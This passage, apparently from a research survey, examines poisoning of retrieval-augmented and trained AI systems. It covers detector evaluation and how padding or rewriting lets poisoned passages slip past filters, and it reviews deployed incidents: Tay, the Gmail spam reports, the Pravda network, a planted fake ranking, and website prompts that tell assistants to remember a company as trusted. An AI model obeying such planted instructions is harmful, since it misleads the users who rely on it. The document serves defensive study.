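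Another option is to change the search itself. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, scored each document by a mixture of embedding similarity v and BM25 word matching b,

score = α·v + (1 − α)·b,

with both measures scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attack used pairs of documents optimised for embedding similarity. In a corpus of 67,941 computer security discussions, both documents of a pair reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks with embeddings alone and in none with the mixture. When the attacker optimised for both measures, 20 to 44 per cent of attacks got through, in a smaller sample of 2,000 documents.

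In a sample of Wikipedia articles, however, both documents reached the top five every time, with or without word matching. Thornton counted those attacks as failures only because the planted documents also turned up for harmless questions. Word matching probably wouldn't stop a text that copies the question either, since that text contains all the question's words.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

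Filters work before the model answers, while tracing starts from a wrong answer and looks for the text that caused it, so that the operator can delete it. *Who Taught the Lie?*, presented at a security conference in 2026, introduced a tracing method called RAGOrigin and tested it on 15 attacks. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, describe the method as assigning responsibility for a misleading answer to individual texts in the corpus.

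A passage blamed for a bad answer may be mostly accurate, so *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) looks for the exact words responsible. The system records the passages the model read. After a suspicious answer, it masks a short stretch of that text and reruns the prompt. If masking one sentence about the Arden Mills bridge changes the answer from 1931 back to 1913, that sentence was probably the cause. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but someone has to notice the bad answer and report it honestly.

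TRACE, described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for the attacker's answer before the model replies. It measures the influence of each token in a passage on the model's readiness to begin an answer,

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖,

where y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:" and the gradient is taken with respect to the token's embedding xᵢ. If the same influential words recur in several passages, TRACE checks them a second time and then raises an alarm. Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's weights.

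With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88 per cent of *PoisonedRAG* attacks and raised false alarms for 13 per cent of clean questions. Honest sources that agree can look like a coordinated attack. The false-alarm rate was 39 per cent on 17 sets of clean passages, chosen because at least three passages in each set supported the correct answer. An attack that plants a single text would probably escape detection, because nothing would recur across the passages.

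Removing the planted passages usually undoes the damage. With five planted passages per question, *PoisonedRAG* made Llama-3-8B give the attacker's answer to 90 NQ questions that it had not answered that way before. When Dahal and Xiong took the planted passages out of the prompt, the false answer disappeared in 87 of those cases. But in 91 of the 92 successful attacks, at least one planted passage was enough on its own to produce the false answer, so removing only four of the five may not stop the attack.

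### What success rates hide

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five datasets. According to Thornton's summary, combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) quote a result that detectors which examine a passage's content had "negligible impact" on optimised attacks.

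Most tests of these defences compare attack success rates with and without the defence. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong objected that a defence can prevent some false answers and cause others. They recorded four answers to each question, from clean and from poisoned passages, with and without the defence. The net benefit under attack is the number of false answers the defence prevents minus the number it introduces.

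With one planted passage per question, their version of TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers on 100 HotpotQA questions but introduced 20 others, leaving the total at 60. This count, like many in the field, included any reply containing the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the 40 changed replies, they found that 16 of the 20 preventions were real, but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

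The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two defences. On NQ with one planted passage, a search for the attacker's answer found it in 46 of 100 replies with TrustRAG and 42 with a version of RobustRAG. A language model that judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer counted 7 with TrustRAG and 20 with RobustRAG. However, the model was often uncertain, and its verdicts on endorsement matched those of human readers in 69 of 100 cases, or 64 of 69 when both gave a definite verdict.

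Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased its endorsement of the false answer, as scored by the judge, from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on NQ.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that examine only the passages' retrieval scores, such as the gap between them. They set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of clean questions would trigger a false alarm. On HotpotQA, the score-gap detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that planted one passage, but none of the 96 that planted five. A single planted passage stands out from four ordinary ones, but when all five are planted, there is probably little left to compare them with.

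### Detectors that rank well but fail at their threshold

A detector gives each passage a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its quality with AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks passages, not how well it performs at the particular threshold a working system uses.

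Suppose a filter removes passages that score above 0.5, and clean passages score between 0.01 and 0.05 while poisoned ones score around 0.9. An attacker rewords the poisoned passages so that they score 0.2. They still rank above every clean passage, so AUROC stays at 1, but all of them now pass the filter.

Kumar and Sahaym observed a similar failure in October 2026. The poisoned texts in their medical test set were shorter than the clean ones, so they padded the poison to a normal length with shuffled words from clean texts. A detector they had trained still had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6 per cent of the poison at its own threshold. A threshold chosen afterwards to allow 5 per cent false alarms would have reduced that to 32.1 per cent. TrustRAG's clustering missed none of the poison before padding and 82.7 per cent after it.

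The detector had learned to treat short texts as poisoned. A different type of model, trained on the same features, still caught every poisoned text after the padding. But when the researchers removed both the difference in length and the copied question, the first detector's AUROC fell to 0.503, and no threshold could have helped. These changes also made the attack much weaker, as only 18 per cent of the altered texts still reached the search results.

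In one test, the copied question was deleted from *PoisonedRAG*'s published Natural Questions texts and nothing else was changed. In a corpus of 24,295 documents, 93 per cent of the edited passages were still retrieved. RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19.1 per cent of the original texts and 76.3 per cent of the edited ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758.

TrustRAG's clustering removed at least 98 per cent of the poison from a fixed set of ten passages, whether or not the five false passages contained the question, because they still resembled each other. When it was applied to the retriever's top five passages, it removed 99 per cent of the poison with the question included and 85 per cent with the question deleted. With the question included, the top five were all poison for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84. Returning nothing is reasonable when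 every passage is poison, but such a test provides little evidence of whether the filter can distinguish poison from clean text.

Kumar and Sahaym then checked how 21 published evaluations had made their poisoned passages. In at least eight, the poisoned passages contained the question, and in five others they differed from clean text in length or by repeating phrases. In one of these five, clean passages had exactly 100 words and poisoned ones mostly had between 119 and 162, so counting words detected the poisoned passages with an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how often the defence rejected clean passages at the threshold it used.

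That omission can hide a large loss of clean passages. On financial documents, TrustRAG's clustering missed under 1 per cent of the poison but discarded 66.5 per cent of the clean passages. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a system that fetches ten clean passages per question would lose at least one of them for about 40 per cent of questions, if the errors are independent.

Kumar and Sahaym tested only 40 questions per corpus and reimplemented most of the defences themselves. An attacker who could query their detector and rewrote each document until it passed got 97.7 per cent of the poisoned documents through. ShieldRAG did better against an attacker who knew its first filter. Ten rewriting attempts per question raised the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 20 to 27 per cent, but Wei and colleagues had the attacker adapt only to that filter, not to the later stages.

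## What has been observed in deployed systems, 2016 to 2026

Attacks on deployed systems are harder to interpret than laboratory experiments. An experimenter knows which data is poisoned and can train a clean model for comparison. Someone studying a commercial system from outside usually sees only its output, and a false answer may come from the training data, a page the system fetched or something it stored in an earlier conversation. Many reports describe an attempt without showing that it had any effect.

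### Systems that learn from their users

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting abuse. MITRE ATLAS lists this as a poisoning incident. According to its entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users of the forum 4chan coordinated to fill them with racist language. They also used a "repeat after me" function that made Tay post whatever they typed.

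A bot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, so those posts are not evidence that Tay's training was altered. According to the entry, Tay later used such language unprompted with other people, which does suggest learning. But Microsoft's apology did not explain how the attack worked, and PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay had learned the phrases it repeated. The attack probably altered Tay's training, but these accounts don't prove it.

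*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts by spammers to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept similar ones. In their 2008 study of SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could never get an attack email labelled as legitimate. The Gmail spammers could supply that label themselves because Gmail lets users correct the filter.

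Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the four attempts changed the filter's decisions. Google evidently noticed them, and a campaign that it missed would not be in his account. He recommends three precautions:

- limiting how many training examples any one user or small group can contribute;
- running the retrained filter beside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their decisions;
- refusing to launch a filter that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

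The first makes an attacker acquire more accounts, and criminals can buy these on black markets. The other two resemble RONI, the defence Nelson and colleagues proposed, but test a whole retrained filter rather than single emails.

The third case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and see how antivirus programs classify them. In 2020, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had run one sample through a tool that rewrites program code and uploaded many variants within a short time. The variants all had the same compile time, and their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar. Most would not run, but several antivirus companies still labelled them as that ransomware.

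According to MITRE ATLAS, the variants poisoned the dataset that detectors learn from. But the entry cites no published report and identifies neither the uploader nor any model that became less accurate. The case therefore shows that an outsider got misleading examples into a shared source of training data, but not whether training on them did any harm. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues demonstrated such harm in a laboratory. They added small malicious patterns to harmless files, which led antivirus programs to flag the files and so poisoned classifiers trained on those labels.

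An attacker may also reach training data through an ordinary security failure. In another 2020 case in the catalogue, a misconfigured server let an outside researcher register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The repository contained keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. An attacker with such access could have corrupted the company's models, according to the entry, which records no change to the data.

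### Artists and website owners

Some people poison data to discourage developers from using their work without permission. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described in 2023 and released in January 2024. It works much like feature collision. For example, the program can slightly change the pixels in an artist's picture of a dog so that an image generator extracts the features of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures, with captions that mention a dog, starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

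Shan and colleagues corrupted the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, for a single prompt with fewer than 100 poisoned pictures. A training set may contain billions of pictures but comparatively few on any one subject, and the attacker competes only with those few. The researchers trained the poisoned models themselves, though, whereas an artist who posts a picture treated with Nightshade can't know whether a developer will collect it or whether the changes will survive data cleaning. In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that recognises Nightshade's changes almost every time and can remove them.

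Website owners also have tools to use against crawlers. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules into an endless maze of generated pages, which it can fill with random text. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, introduced a similar maze two months later, but filled it with true statements so that it would waste crawlers' time without spreading errors. Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, asks site owners to add links that lead crawlers to faulty training data.

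None of these projects included a before-and-after test of a commercial model. Random text is also the easiest to filter out, and the filters that Graf and colleagues tested rejected even most genuine pages. Code with subtle errors might pass the filters more often, but models also learn from a great deal of working code.

### The Pravda network in chatbots' answers

The largest dispute about poisoning in live systems concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have very few readers, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The organisation concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI systems rather than people, and called this "LLM grooming".

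On 6 March 2025, the misinformation tracker NewsGuard published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Moscow-based network, and reported that they repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. According to the full text, archived by the AI Incident Database, each prompt had three versions: one asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true, and one was written as if by someone who wanted to produce misinformation. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which he had not done, six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had.

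*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard's report. The researchers ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
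| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits found links to Pravda at fairly similar rates, so they disagree mainly about how often chatbots repeated the false claims. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. In NewsGuard's third version, the user asks the chatbot to write propaganda, so the user is not being misled.

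Neither audit shows that Pravda's pages caused most of the false answers. In NewsGuard's test, about 151 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 of all 450 responses linked to a Pravda article, and some of those rejected the claim. At least 95 of the false answers did not link to Pravda, partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. In the second audit, Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

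Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Fourteen of the links came from NewsGuard's prompts and the other 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for a wide range of prompts.

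That argument counts against a broad influence on chatbots, but it can't rule out deliberate poisoning of search results. A planted page competes with other pages that match the question, so it should do best where there are few of them, whether or not its author chose the subject for that reason. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* was also much less successful in the laboratory when there were extra texts with correct answers.

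Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what Western media cover. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) noted earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting such voids. The two explanations are compatible, because an operator who publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without looking for them.

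Links to the network's articles have also appeared on more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains among Wikipedia's source links and in Community Notes, the corrections X users attach to posts. DFRLab is the digital forensics group of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

### The Pravda network in training data

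A chatbot that links to an article probably fetched it while answering, so the audits mostly concern retrieval. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in training data. Common Crawl's archives contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Pravda makes its pages easy to collect by publishing a directory of them for crawlers.

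To find out whether such pages reach a model's weights, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of an article and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. This was impossible for Pravda, since the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. The researchers tried older material instead:

- **RT.** The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
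- **Doppelgänger.** Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to this Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the texts the researchers tried.
- **Glassbridge.** Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from many sites in this pro-Chinese network, because their text appears only after a browser runs the page's code. Press releases on the same network loaded normally, and the model reproduced one of them almost word for word.

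The RT result is good evidence that the article, or copies of it, was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model would present the article's claims as fact when someone asks about the subject. RT also wrote the article for human readers, and nothing in the test indicates that RT intended to influence a model, so this may not be poisoning by the usual definition.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that Pravda's articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russia. It cites Souly and colleagues' study, in which 250 documents planted a backdoor, but that backdoor had a rare trigger, whereas claims about the war in Ukraine compete with a vast amount of other reporting. The prediction is more plausible for obscure claims and for languages with little training text. Researchers can test it once a large open model with more recent training data is available.

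### A planted page in live search

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain ran a test by publishing an article on his own website about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, he said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also published an article about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for that subject during their conversation, the results included the officers Germain had invented.

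A day is too short for a developer to train and release a model, so the claim must have come through retrieval. Germain also had to get his page into a real search index and have it rank high enough to be retrieved. Most laboratory studies skip both steps by adding the poison to their own corpus. But he didn't need to predict anyone's question, because he had invented the subject and no other page could answer it.

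That made the test easy. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article that ranked her first, the AI she tested still named Germain. By then, the BBC and several blogs had written about his claim. Germain thinks this coverage gave his page an advantage, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. Two attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit the laboratory results on competing texts.

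Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain found AI answers that drew on self-promotional pages about medical products and retirement accounts. He also cited an unnamed study in which, about 44 per cent of the time, ChatGPT's sources for questions about the best product included a list by a company that ranked itself first. Such a list may be accurate, so it is often hard to distinguish advertising from poisoning.

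Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that by June 2026 Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, and cited a Cornell Tech paper on how hard such a rule is to enforce at the source. In October, an interviewer asked Google's John Mueller about companies that publish lists to rank well in AI search. He advised against such tactics because the systems would eventually catch up, which implies that some of the tactics still worked (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

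### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies were trying to add to these notes through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and also found free tools for making them.

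If this attack works, it influences only the person who clicked the button, but it may do so in many later conversations. It does not change the model's weights or a shared corpus. It resembles the attack in *MemoryDojo*, except that the text arrives as the user's own request, so the assistant may treat it as coming from the user.

Microsoft counted attempts, and found enough prompts to show that the practice had spread well beyond a few experimenters. The count does not measure how often an assistant stored the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

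### What real attackers do

The people in these incidents used simple methods that didn't require calculating gradients. The Gmail spammers clicked a button many times, the VirusTotal uploader used a ready-made tool, and Germain wrote a blog post. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the same point about attacks on machine learning in general in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Drawing on three industry case studies and a review of papers from leading security conferences, they argued that security teams give low priority to the attacks studied in academic research because real attackers succeed with cheaper tactics. They wanted researchers to describe the whole system around a model and to include the attacker's costs in the threat model.

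In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied types of attack, including poisoning and backdoors. Every type applied to some of the systems participants described. But researchers studying these attacks often assumed that attackers could access the training data, the model or other information that outsiders rarely have in practice.

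Researchers have also underestimated what attackers can control or know. Nelson and colleagues, for example, assumed that a spammer could not choose how their emails were labeled in the training data. Many retrieval papers treat knowing the exact wording of a question as a special advantage for the attacker, although someone who invents a subject or a product name largely controls what people will ask about it.

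The field record is biased toward crude campaigns, which leave traces that a security team can find. Clean-label poisoning and backdoors are designed to escape notice. Carlini and colleagues' search for abused domains, for instance, could have missed a small, careful attack. The lack of confirmed backdoors from web poisoning is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than a lack of confirmed spam campaigns would be for spam.

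Powerful attackers are also still worth studying. The Clearview case supports Koh and colleagues' principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy, since a single configuration error can expose private code and data. A worst-case proof, such as the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues or of Levine and Feizi, also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, within its stated limits. Laboratory work can also precede real attacks by years, as when Nelson and colleagues described the poisoning of a spam filter nearly a decade before Bursztein's reports from Gmail.

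But an operator can't tell from a worst-case result which attack to expect, and strong protection can greatly reduce accuracy, as differential privacy did in Geiping and colleagues' tests. Limiting how much any one user can contribute reduces accuracy far less, and it addresses the method spammers used against Gmail.
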